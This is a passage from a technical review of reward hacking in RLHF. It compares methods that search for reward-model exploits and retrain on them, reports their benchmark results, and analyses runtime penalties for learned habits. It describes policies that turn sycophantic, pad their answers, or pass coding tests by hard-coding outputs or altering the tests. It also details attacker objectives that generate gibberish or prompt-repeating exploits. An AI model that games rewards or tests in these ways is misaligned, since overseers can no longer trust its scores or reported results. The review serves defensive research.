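The results roughly match the shape that Gao and colleagues predicted. Under the $\log k$ formula, half the benefit of four rounds comes from the second round, 29% from the third and 21% from the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also found that gains shrank after three rounds for most methods.

The agreement is weaker support for the formula than it looks. Because all the comparisons are kept, $k$ rounds also provide $k$ times as much data as one round. If each doubling of the data adds about the same amount of accuracy, as Stiennon and colleagues found, the growing dataset could produce a similar logarithmic curve by itself. Later rounds also had less room for improvement, as the proxy's scores drew closer to the gold model's.

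The most successful arrangement also doesn't match the derivation. Gao and colleagues assumed that each round continues from the last policy and covers a fraction of the total distance. Wolf and colleagues' best policies restarted each round and covered the whole distance against one reward model. Their improvement came from better reward models, which would mean better values of $a$ and $b$, which the derivation holds constant.

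The setup that continued from the last policy was the one that failed, but its rounds were far longer than the formula recommends. With the same illustrative coefficients, a single round of 200 nats loses 0.8 points of gold reward, and four such rounds would lose 3.4. In the formula, extra rounds help only if each one stops before over-optimisation causes a loss. A proper test would hold the total distance fixed and vary the number of rounds, but Wolf and colleagues held the length of each round fixed.

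### What models this small can show

The experiment shows that fresh comparisons can reduce over-optimisation even with almost no KL penalty, and that a corrected reward model does not necessarily repair a damaged policy. Neither result seems to depend on the models being small. The sizes of the effects are much less certain, because the gold model was 44 to 100 times as large as the proxies, every response had at most 256 tokens, and all the instructions came from one benchmark. Wolf and colleagues justify the small policy by citing Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly affected the shape of over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes.

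Some of the practical advice could change with scale. Ensembles of old reward models did poorly at 70 million parameters, but at 160 million they did nearly as well as keeping all the data. Larger reward models also tend to over-optimise more slowly, so continuing from the previous policy might be less dangerous with them. The advice to keep old comparisons seems more likely to hold, since it relies mainly on the well-known benefit of more data.

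Because the simulated labeller is never wrong, the experiments may also make iteration look easier than it would be with people. Human labellers would have to judge responses that several rounds of training had selected for high scores, and some might have been selected because earlier labellers liked them for the wrong reasons.

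## Automated searches for exploits, and retraining on what they find

Fresh comparisons reveal an exploit only after a policy has learned it, and people still have to label those comparisons. An automated search can look for exploits before the main training run. If developers can also use a rule to identify the worse response in each pair, they can build adversarial pairs without human labels. The rule will sometimes be wrong, though, and each wrong label trains the reward model to give a good response a lower score.

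*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested one such method, Adv-RM, from the search for exploits through to new policy training runs.

### How Adv-RM builds a pair

Adv-RM needs two reward models: a target, whose exploits the developers want to find, and a second model for checking the target's scores. It uses reinforcement learning to train a language model, the attacker, to write responses that the target scores above average and the second model scores as low as possible.

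The researchers first rescale both models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let $R_1$ be the target's score, $R_2$ the second model's score, and $T(x)$ the target's average score for ordinary responses to prompt $x$. The attacker's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x),\\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

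The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. A large λ matters because two reward models can both score a response above average, but by different amounts. Suppose one response scores 4 on the target and 1 on the second model, while another scores 0.5 and −2. With λ = 1, their rewards are 3 and 2.5, so the attacker would learn to write the first, which both models score above average. With λ = 10, the rewards are −6 and 20.5, so the attacker would learn to write the second.

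With so much weight on the second model, the attacker could also earn a high reward by writing responses that are bad by both models' scores. The threshold $T(x)$ rules this out, because a response below it loses the large constant $C$. (The paper's appendix gives $C$ as −25, but the formula works as described only if it is +25.)

The researchers then filter the responses that the attacker generated during training. They keep a response if the target scores it above $T(x)$ and its weighted difference, $R_1 - \lambda R_2$, is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. If the differences were normally distributed, about one ordinary response in 40 would pass the second test.

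Each remaining exploit becomes the rejected response in a pair. The preferred response is an ordinary answer to the same prompt, chosen from those the target scores above its average for that prompt, to avoid labelling a poor answer as the better one. The target still scores the exploit higher, so it ranks every new pair wrongly. The researchers add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. Then they attack the new model and repeat the process. After two rounds, the attacks no longer worked.

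To check that each part of the search was necessary, they removed the parts one at a time in a simulated setup with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They counted an attack as successful if the target model scored a response above average but the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The full method succeeded 93% of the time. Success fell to 73% without the filter, 16% with equal weights on the two reward models, and zero without the threshold.

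### Attacks on three leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three open reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a public test of how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The three were Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model and NVIDIA's Nemotron models with 70 billion and 340 billion parameters. Here an attack succeeded if the target scored the exploit higher than the other response in the pair and a judge considered the exploit worse. The judges were two language models and four people who did not know which method had produced each response.

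| Target | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Over-optimised policy, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The human figures come from about 50 pairs for each method, so their standard errors are around 5 or 6 points. Even 50 successes out of 50 would be compatible with a true rate of about 94%.

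The last column is for a policy trained normally on the target, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. In the simulated setup, such a policy often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The attacker's exploits were much cruder. Skywork 27B gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, Nemotron 70B to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to responses without punctuation.

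On Nemotron 70B, the human judges and Llama 405B disagreed widely. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that exploits can also fool a language model acting as judge. If so, the low figure reflects the judge's errors more than any weakness in the attack.

Exploits transferred poorly between reward models. Attacks on other models had a weak effect on Skywork 27B, and none carried over between the two Nemotron models. This is partly because Nemotron 70B was the second model in the attacks on the other two, so the search selected exploits that Nemotron 70B scored low. But the attack on Nemotron 70B used a different second model, and its exploits still did not work on Nemotron 340B. Developers therefore probably have to run a new search for each reward model rather than reuse one model's adversarial pairs to protect another.

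The method also depends on this lack of transfer. If both reward models overrate an exploit, the attacker gets a low reward for writing it, so the search misses it. Even separately pretrained reward models can share mistakes, such as the overrating of lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found, and Adv-RM would miss exploits of that kind.

### Training on the corrected reward model

To test the corrected reward models, the researchers trained new policies on them. With real preference data and 8-billion-parameter models, policies stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. Llama 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron 70B judged the responses to 128 held-out prompts. In the simulated setup, the gold reward hardly declined after its peak, and responses lengthened less than with an ordinary reward model. The method matched or outperformed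 ensembles that averaged the scores or subtracted a penalty for disagreement.

The best gold reward rose only slightly. This is less than the curve fitted by Gao and colleagues would suggest if the correction had simply lowered $b$, the coefficient for the proxy's errors. With the earlier illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold reward returns to zero at a distance of about 12. Lowering $b$ to 0.31 would double that distance, but it would also raise the peak by more than half. Adv-RM seems to have removed severe exploits that a policy reaches late in training, while leaving most of the milder errors that limit progress earlier on. (The comparison is loose, because the step counts come from the runs on real data and the small rise in the peak from the simulated ones.)

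The reward model's RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. Accuracy improved on difficult chat pairs and reasoning but fell by about a point on ordinary chat.

Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policies worse. The researchers think the reward model overfitted to the exploits because they were too similar. Training an attacker by reinforcement learning would naturally produce similar exploits, because the attacker, like an ordinary policy, settles on whatever trick works best. Examples from a second attacker with a different trick might be more useful than another thousand from the first.

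The full process took 672 GPU-hours, against 224 for ordinary RLHF. Each round requires 192 GPU-hours for the attacker and 32 for a new reward model, so the search accounts for most of the extra compute. A developer could spend the same money on more human comparisons or a larger reward model, but the experiments did not compare these options. They also varied the reward model while keeping β fixed, so they don't show whether adversarial pairs would allow a weaker KL penalty.

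### Whether an unusual response is a bad one

Adv-RM's labels depend on the assumption that a response unlike the good answers in the preference data is probably poor. Bukharin and colleagues argue for this assumption, and they treat strong disagreement between reward models as a sign that a response is out of distribution.

They tested the link between disagreement and quality in the simulated setup. Among ordinary responses, the correlation between disagreement and gold score was only −0.05. Among the attacker's responses, which had much higher disagreement, it was −0.70. The target's scores were similar in both groups, so they do not explain the difference. Disagreement therefore seems to indicate poor quality when it is extreme, and almost nothing when it is ordinary. The researchers take this as a reason to use disagreement for finding exploits rather than as a penalty throughout policy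 training, where it may mostly add noise. (The paper uses the same symbol for plain disagreement and for the weighted difference $R_1 - \lambda R_2$. If the test used the weighted version, the strong correlation mainly shows that the second model and the gold model agree about bad responses.)

This evidence supports a narrower claim than the assumption. The attacker trained specifically to write responses that the second model scored low, so its output is not a fair sample of unusual responses. Suppose every good answer in the preference data is long, and the attacker writes an excellent two-line answer. If only the target scores it highly, Adv-RM will label it an exploit. In about a fifth of the pairs for the two Nemotron models, human judges did not consider the supposed exploit worse, and some of those pairs may be cases of this kind. That error rate is no higher than the rate of disagreement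 between labellers and researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study. But human disagreement is partly random, whereas these errors would all push the reward model against unfamiliar kinds of good responses.

A response does not earn a high score just by being out of distribution. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for exploits outside natural language. Their attacker writes ordinary text, then a fixed mapping replaces each token with another before the reward model scores the result. The attacker learns only from those scores, with no KL penalty. The target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2.

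GPT-5's answers to 100 test prompts scored 17.5 on average. Gibberish from the attacker averaged 33.6 with one mapping and 43.8 with another. With the second mapping, all 800 responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random strings of tokens averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5's answer.

The two kinds of nonsense would have very different value as training data. At those average scores, a pair that ranks GPT-5's answer above random tokens has a loss of about one billionth, so the reward model would learn nothing from it. A pair that ranks the answer above the second kind of gibberish has a loss of 26. Useful adversarial pairs need responses that the reward model overrates, and these are rare even though unusual responses are easy to produce.

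A KL penalty may also be enough to discourage gibberish. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the first 100 tokens a probability of one in 10,000, and the rest add nothing to the log ratio because the text repeats itself. A policy that always produces this sequence then has a log ratio of about 920 nats. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 46 points, more than the 26 points that the gibberish gains over GPT-5's answer. A response that repeats the prompt or leaves out punctuation is much more probable under the reference policy, so the penalty would discourage it less. Adversarial pairs are therefore most useful for exploits written in fairly ordinary language, which is where Adv-RM searches.

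### Other ways to make the pairs

Three other methods build pairs without human labels, and none needs a second reward model.

*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that searches for a reward model's mistakes during text generation instead of training an attacker. It looks for bad responses with high scores and good responses with low scores. To find an underrated good response, REFORM uses a policy trained on the preference data. At each step, it takes the policy's five most likely next tokens and picks one that gives the partial response a low reward, with an adjustment to keep the text fluent. To find an overrated bad response, it uses a policy trained on the same data with every label reversed and steers towards high rewards.

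REFORM makes these variants for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work had found to be especially influential. It keeps only the variants that the reward model misranks, which are good variants scored below the pair's rejected response and bad variants scored above its preferred response.

The method in *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), also called RRM (robust reward model), borrows responses from other prompts in the dataset instead of searching for exploits. If longer responses win 80% of the original comparisons, a reward model can be right 80% of the time by choosing the longer one and ignoring the prompt. RRM pairs an on-topic response with a borrowed one and always labels the on-topic response as better. A long, polished response loses these comparisons when it answers the wrong question, so length and polish predict the label less well. If both responses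 come from other prompts, RRM labels the pair a tie.

Most borrowed responses are too easy to reject, so the researchers ran an ordinary reward model on half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. This increased the training set from 700,000 to 2.4 million pairs.

Crome, from Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, uses a separate language model to rewrite responses. That model first lists the qualities that ought to determine the preference, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites a response to improve or worsen one of them while changing as little else as possible. Crome also presents pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. If Δ is the difference between two scores, the loss for a tie is

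$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is smallest when the scores are equal. It is 0.69 at Δ = 0 and 1.13 at Δ = 2. Like RRM, Crome keeps mainly the pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

| Method | Source of the examples | Basis for the label | Tests after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | An attacker trained against two reward models | An ordinary response beats the exploit | RewardBench and full reinforcement learning runs, followed past their peak |
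| REFORM | Text generation guided by the reward model | The preferences that the generating policy learned | Altered test pairs, best-of-16, DPO, and PPO with early stopping |
| RRM | Responses to other prompts | On-topic beats off-topic; two off-topic responses tie | RewardBench, best-of-8, best-of-64 and DPO |
| Crome | Rewrites by a language model, and answers moved to unrelated questions | The rewriting instruction; answers to an unrelated question tie | RewardBench, altered benchmark pairs and best-of-n up to 32 |

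### Where the automatic labels can go wrong

RRM's rule is the simplest, and it is nearly always right when both responses are harmless. It assumes that even a rejected response is an acceptable answer to its own prompt, which is doubtful for the safety data in the training set. If the rejected response gives dangerous instructions, the rule still ranks it above a harmless answer to some other question. This flaw evidently had little effect, because accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs rose from 78.5% to 83.9%.

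The rule also limits RRM to correcting exploits that raise the score whatever the prompt, such as length or a stock opening phrase, because borrowed responses cannot reveal exploits that depend on the prompt. A borrowed response never repeats the current prompt, for example, so RRM would not generate the exploit that worked on Skywork 27B. Flattery that agrees with an opinion in the prompt would be hard to catch for the same reason.

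REFORM's labels assume that a policy trained on certain preferences will still follow them while the search steers it towards unusual scores. In one published example, the prompt asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The preferred answer in the dataset suggests glitter and scores 3.2, and the rejected answer suggests dirt or cat litter and scores 0.7. REFORM's variant of the preferred answer is a rambling, misspelt refusal that scores −3.6. The method would rank this refusal above the cat litter answer. That ranking is defensible if only harmlessness matters, but training on it also teaches the reward model to tolerate bad writing and needless refusals. Pathmanathan and Huang used automatic labels because human labels are expensive, and note that developers could have people check the variants.

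In Crome, the label depends on whether the rewrite did what the instruction asked. Its theoretical guarantee assumes ideal rewrites that change one relevant quality at a time without changing irrelevant features such as length. In practice, adding a missing fact also makes an answer longer, so training on the rewritten pair can still reward length. The ties are meant to offset this by pairing the same two answers with a question for which neither the fact nor the length should matter. Every version of Crome with ties did better on the benchmarks than a version without them.

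Crome's lead over RRM also depends on which model rewrites the responses. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the rewriter, Crome beat RRM by 5.3 points on RewardBench for a 9-billion-parameter reward model that compares two responses directly. With the smaller, open model Gemma-3-27B, the lead was 2.6 points. Some of Crome's improvement therefore probably comes from the rewriting model's knowledge.

### Benchmark scores and training runs

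RRM raised a 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose by 14 points on difficult chat pairs but fell by four on reasoning. With DPO, the improved reward model also raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 33.5% to 52.5%.

Correcting for length alone would have produced most of that gain. ODIN, an earlier method that separates length from quality in the reward, reached 48.3% in the same comparison. It also did slightly better than RRM on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. RRM's tie labels made little difference, since removing them lowered the win rate by less than a percentage point and raised the overall MT-Bench score.

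A planted exploit gives clearer evidence that RRM corrects for more than response length. Liu, Xiong and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data. They later added it at random to a policy's responses and used each reward model to choose the best of 8 or 64 responses. The ordinary reward model favoured responses with the phrase. RRM selected them less often, although the method was not given the phrase in advance.

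Crome also tests its reward model on reWordBench, which alters responses in ways that should not change their ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. The model did better than the other reward models on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. But its accuracy was still 20% lower than on the original pairs, compared with 22% for RRM.

In best-of-n tests with GPT-4 as judge, Crome's selections won 28% of comparisons with RRM's and lost 14% at n = 4, and won 45% and lost 22% at n = 32. Crome's lead grew mostly because ties became rarer as the two reward models chose from more candidates. Its share of comparisons with a winner hardly changed, from 66% to 67%. This is good evidence that Crome selects better responses, but not that its advantage increases under stronger optimisation. Best-of-32 also reaches a KL divergence of only 2.5 nats, far below the levels at which Gao and colleagues'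 reinforcement learning runs over-optimised.

REFORM's accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. However, REFORM was on average less affected by padding, repeated phrases and misspellings, though slightly more by capitalised words. Policies trained on it were as fluent as before and, according to Gemini, slightly less harmful. The PPO runs stopped early, so they could not show whether over-optimisation would begin later.

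REFORM's search was much more reliable than random changes or prompts about particular attributes at finding underrated good responses, but only about as good as those methods at finding overrated bad ones. The overrated responses matter more for over-optimisation because a policy can exploit only responses whose scores are too high, while an underrated good response may limit how much the policy improves.

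REFORM gives a reason to retrain the reward model from scratch. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead fine-tuned the existing model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 68.8% to 51.5%, close to chance. Adding a penalty on changes to the model's internal representations raised that figure by less than a percentage point.

Bukharin and colleagues ran the only direct comparison between two of these methods in extended reinforcement learning. RRM performed well, but training was considerably more stable with Adv-RM. RewardBench scores alone would have suggested the opposite, since Adv-RM gained less than a point there and RRM gained 3.5 in its own paper. Those gains come from different models and data, and Adv-RM's developers ran the comparison. Still, the result suggests that scores on a benchmark of mostly ordinary responses do little to predict how long a reward model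 will withstand training. The two methods can also be combined, because RRM's borrowed responses weaken broad biases such as a preference for length, while Adv-RM's attacker finds exploits specific to one reward model.

### Newer attacks and repairs

Adv-RM stopped after two rounds because its own attack no longer worked, but resisting that one attack is a weak test of robustness. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, point out that neither Adv-RM nor RRM was evaluated against standard attacks from other areas of language modelling. They tested several, including spelling changes, word substitutions guided by the reward model's gradients, and unrelated sentences inserted into a response. Some attacks tried 256 edited versions of a response at each of up to 512 steps. A smaller search could make reward models look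 more robust than they are.

Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others, while combining methods gave broader protection and improved accuracy on ordinary comparisons. Tamber and colleagues report that policies trained on the resulting reward models showed less reward hacking. Their labelling rule for edits and inserted sentences is also safer than Adv-RM's. It requires only that a corrupted copy of a response not score higher than the original, so unfamiliar responses never have to be labelled as bad.

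*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) replaces Adv-RM's second reward model with a classifier, the Auditor, that estimates the probability $A$ that a response is genuinely good. The attacker's objective is the average of $R + \lambda\log A$ minus a KL penalty. If λ = 1, an estimate of 0.5 lowers the attacker's reward by 0.7 points and an estimate of 0.01 lowers it by 4.6, so the attacker has to find exploits that the Auditor does not recognise. The KL penalty keeps the search within plausible language and concentrates it on exploits that a policy trained with a KL penalty could also reach.

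Other researchers start from the reward model's biases rather than from individual exploits. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 scored pairs and identified six possible biases, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning on data built from these biases improved three reward models on two benchmarks of reward hacking and judging bias and largely preserved their general accuracy.

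*HARVE* (2026) uses adversarial pairs to edit a reward model without retraining it. A reward model's last layer multiplies each internal feature of a response by a weight and adds the results. HARVE compares good responses with matched exploits to find combinations of features associated with reward hacking, then removes those combinations from the weights. In a simplified case where accuracy has a weight of 3 and showy formatting has a weight of 1, the edit would set the formatting weight to zero. The paper reports that this edit worked better than fine-tuning across eight reward models. The edit should work best when the model represents the exploit separately from real quality, because otherwise it would remove part of both.

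*RewardExplainer* and *HARVE* report gains on benchmarks, but it is unclear how well their reward models would perform over a long training run. A bias is harder to correct when it occurs together with real quality. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) used a policy whose biased responses, such as those that mentioned AI, were also its better ones. In best-of-n sampling, RRM and two other robust reward models gave the biased responses higher average scores, as did four reward models that had shown no preference for the word "AI" itself. Correcting this would require pairs in which the unbiased response is as good as the biased one, but the policy rarely produced such pairs.

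Even well-known biases persist despite the methods developed so far. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found a bias towards the styles of particular language models and sensitivity to the order of answers. A simple adjustment to the reward models' internal representations, which needed little labelled data, reduced some of these biases but not others.

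## What happens after a reward model has been corrected

Retraining changes which responses a reward model overrates, but some errors always remain, and the next policy can learn to exploit them. A correction lasts only if the remaining errors are harder for the policy to find, or less harmful, than the ones it removed. The most direct check is to train a new policy on the corrected reward model and judge its answers by a measure other than that model's score.

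### A retrained reward model in a new training run

Baldo and colleagues did this with a private reward model for clinical counselling, trained to predict which of two replies a psychologist would prefer. In an earlier run, a language model had read the policy's replies and listed 20 habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. For example, the policy asked several questions at once, restated the patient's words at length before asking anything, and explained the science behind simple activities without being asked.

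The researchers built new preference pairs from replies generated during training. The preferred reply in each pair showed none of the listed habits and scored above the 75th percentile on the old reward model. The rejected reply answered the same prompt and showed at least one habit. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model.

Correcting the reward model barely changed its accuracy on the ordinary test set, which went from 78.48% to 78.61%. When a policy was trained against the corrected model, its reward kept climbing, while its score on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated counselling conversations, rose and then fell. The same pattern had occurred with the old reward model.

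A further run on the new reward model turned up 15 habits. Stacked questions, long restatements, menus of options and lectures on clinical rationale had all been among the first 20, so retraining had at best weakened the incentive for them. This overlap is larger than Baldo and colleagues suggest when they describe the new list as mostly different. Most of the original habits made replies too long, but the policy now also produced curt sign-offs such as "Night." and "Talk soon." Perhaps the new pairs taught the reward model to favour short replies in general, in which case the correction introduced an error of its own.

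This result suggests that one repair may not be enough, but it comes from one task, one reward model and one round of retraining. Wolf and colleagues' policies improved over several rounds, although some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

The choice of pairs may also have weakened the correction. The researchers required preferred replies to score highly under the old reward model, to ensure that they were good. But a reply can also score highly because of an exploit that nobody has listed, and labelling it as preferred would reinforce that exploit. The researchers also do not describe requiring the rejected reply to outscore the preferred one. If the old model already scores the preferred reply 2 points higher, the pair has a loss of only 0.13 and the new model learns little from it. They report no accuracy on held-out pairs containing the listed habits, so one cannot tell whether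 the new model failed to learn the corrections or learned them and had other weaknesses.

Some of these habits may be impossible to correct properly with preference pairs. Opening with "Okay", for example, is a problem only when most replies do it, which a reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot detect. A pair that labels the "Okay" reply as worse trains the model to score the word lower everywhere. In a separate experiment with the original reward model, the policy wrote up to four replies in each conversation with a simulated patient. The reward model received the earlier replies as context and could in principle have penalised repetition, but counselling quality still rose and then fell.

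### Which policy the KL term refers to

Baldo and colleagues' training loss includes a KL regulariser, but the decline is probably not evidence that a KL penalty failed. They used the default loss of prime-rl, an open-source training library. Prime Intellect's *Algorithms*, the library's September 2026 documentation, defines the KL term as 0.001 times the squared log ratio between the current policy and the policy that generated the reply, so the term does not measure distance from the starting model. Baldo and colleagues credit their regulariser to the developers of the Kimi models, and Thinking Machines' *DRO* describes a similar penalty from the same team, also measured from the policy that produced the samples.

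Suppose a token's probability has doubled since the policy generated a reply. The penalty is $0.001 \times (\ln 2)^2$, or about 0.0005. A few steps later, the updated policy generates new replies, and the penalty no longer counts the earlier change. The penalty therefore doesn't limit how far the policy can move over many small steps.

The exact setting is uncertain because the library's defaults change, and another version of Prime Intellect's documentation has no KL term in the default loss. But neither version keeps the policy near its starting point, so the experiment shows how a corrected reward model performs without the usual KL penalty. Adding that penalty might have prevented the decline, but the experiment did not test this.

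### Why Adv-RM looked more successful

Bukharin and colleagues found that their attacks no longer worked after two rounds of Adv-RM. When they trained new policies, however, the result was closer to the counselling one, since the correction delayed the decline but did not prevent it. It is easier for a reward model to resist the same attack again than to hold up in a new training run. The attacker looked only for responses on which two reward models disagreed sharply, whereas an ordinary policy benefits from anything that raises the score, including mild habits that both models reward. A reward model could therefore resist every such attack and still encourage stacked questions.

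The exploits also differed in how easily they could be corrected. Every Adv-RM pair corrected a ranking that the old model had wrong, and a reward model can learn to reject gibberish and repeated prompts without changing how it scores ordinary answers. Counselling habits are harder to correct without also penalising good answers, because they overlap with good practice, such as briefly restating what a patient said.

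*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* offers a direct comparison of several remedies in new training runs. It measured three known exploits: giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees (sycophancy), padding responses, and passing coding tests by hard-coding outputs or altering the tests. One comparison used Adv-RM, and another retrained the reward model on exploits found by the paper's own attacker. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

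| Training | Sycophancy | Response length (tokens) | Code gaming | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 44.8 |
| PPO alone | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 79.2 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% | 70.1 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 72.8 |
| Reward model retrained on the attacker's exploits | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 70.4 |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 78.6 |

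Retraining on the attacker's exploits removed 73% of the increase in sycophancy and 46% of the increase in code gaming. The KL penalty removed 41% and 25%, and the two methods reduced helpfulness by about the same amount. This favours adversarial data, but the table has only one KL setting, and a stronger penalty would probably have suppressed the exploits further while reducing helpfulness more.

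These measures also count only exploits the researchers already knew about, so a policy that replaced sycophancy with a different, unlisted exploit would appear to be fixed. The counselling benchmark rates the whole conversation, so its scores can reflect harm from habits nobody has identified. This is one reason to give its less encouraging result some weight.

### What ordinary accuracy misses

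The two counselling reward models were equally accurate on ordinary pairs but encouraged partly different exploits, so accuracy was a poor guide to either model's weaknesses. *HARVE* introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark designed to expose such weaknesses. It has 1,203 pairs, of which 784 concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two New York attorneys drafted or revised good answers, GPT-5-mini introduced one flaw into a copy of each, and three law students reviewed the results. The flaws include invented authorities, missing steps in an argument and deleted caveats. The flawed copies keep the tone and structure of the originals and are on average 1% longer. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark and include polished answers with errors and answers to a slightly different question.

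Eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of the held-out pairs. Size alone did not determine accuracy, since the largest model averaged 79.9%, which was lower than two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

Five of the eight reward models scored below 50% in at least one of the 13 categories. The worst, a 3-billion-parameter model, preferred the good answer only 21% of the time when the flaw was a missing caveat, although it made no mistakes in one of the reasoning categories. Each legal category has only about 70 test pairs, so a score in the forties might be due to chance, but 21% is too low for that. A policy trained with this reward model would usually gain reward by dropping caveats, so it would tend to learn to drop them.

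Ordinary test sets can hide this because the better answer in a pair often differs in several ways at once. If it is more accurate, more complete and better organised, a reward model can pick it on organisation alone. Matched pairs prevent that. The problem is also easy to miss when the relevant pairs are rare. If the right choice depended on a missing caveat in only 1% of test pairs, raising accuracy on those pairs from 21% to 90% would add 0.7 points to overall accuracy.

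The benchmark measures a reward model's exposure to flaws that GPT-5-mini wrote on request. It doesn't measure which flaws training would exploit, since a policy might never find some of these or might find worse ones.

### Penalties written during training

If correcting a reward model once leaves new errors to exploit, corrections could continue while the policy trains. This is the idea behind Dynalize, the method that produced the lists of counselling habits. It leaves the reward model alone and subtracts penalties from its score:

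$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y).$$

Here $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the buffer of penalties active at step $t$, and $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows behaviour $j$ and 0 otherwise. Baldo and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so a response that scores 1.8 and shows three penalised behaviours has its score reduced to 0.3.

Every five training steps, a large language model (GLM 5.2) reads 32 of the 512 responses in the latest batch and their scores. It looks for flaws that the higher-scoring responses share and writes each as a rule that can be checked on a single response. A rule needs examples from at least two prompts, and a second check discards it if an active penalty already covers the behaviour. At most one new rule joins the buffer of active penalties each time. A smaller judge model then checks every new response against all the penalties in the buffer. A penalty is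 removed once no sampled response triggers it. Training continues while GLM 5.2 works on the next proposal.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. For the creative-writing task, they used a public reward model trained on people's preferences between stories.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Writing, best | Writing, final |
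|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

MindEval is scored from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench, the writing benchmark, from 0 to 100. The final Dynalize policies beat the best checkpoints from ordinary training, so early stopping alone would not have matched them. The quality of the Dynalize policies still fell after their best checkpoint, but by less than half as much as in ordinary training. Dynalize also beat ordinary training in conversations with several replies and with the retrained reward model.

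The ordinary runs had become very repetitive. Over 90% of the counselling replies triggered at least one of the 20 penalties, and the average reply triggered more than four, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. Almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The repetition also appeared in the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scores directly. The share of reasoning traces that mentioned the online forum the story prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

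GLM 5.2 also played the patients in MindEval and graded the conversations, so the benchmark might have favoured a policy trained to match its preferences. Regrading of the same conversations by two other language models gave leads of 0.46 and 0.64 points late in training, compared with 0.45 from GLM, so a bias peculiar to GLM is unlikely. But about half of the lead comes from one of the five criteria, which rates natural phrasing and avoiding templates, so it overlaps heavily with the penalties. The lead on the other four ranges from 0.19 to 0.35.

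The judge adds the most work, because it has to read about 100,000 responses in a 200-step run. Baldo and colleagues argue that this is still less work than retraining the reward model and training the policy again from the start.

The method also reacts late. Until a penalty covered them, replies opening with "Okay" spread as they had in the ordinary run. If a habit occurs independently in 2% of responses, the chance that a given sample contains it under at least two different prompts is about 13%, compared with 84% if it occurs in 10% of responses. A rare but serious exploit could therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

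A policy could also exploit the penalties. The judge gives a yes-or-no verdict, so a reply with six questions is penalised no more than a reply with two. A habit that raises the score by more than 0.5 still produces a net gain after the penalty, which may be why some of the most common habits never disappeared. The policy may also find variants that the judge does not detect, although GLM 5.2 can write a new penalty if it detects them.

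Some penalties may also be mistaken. One counselling rule penalises hedges such as "tell me if this misses the mark", which some therapists might consider good practice. In the legal pairs of *HARVE*, the flaw is a missing caveat. Whether hedging is an exploit therefore depends on the task, and Dynalize uses a language model to make that judgement.

### A detector that discounts suspect rewards

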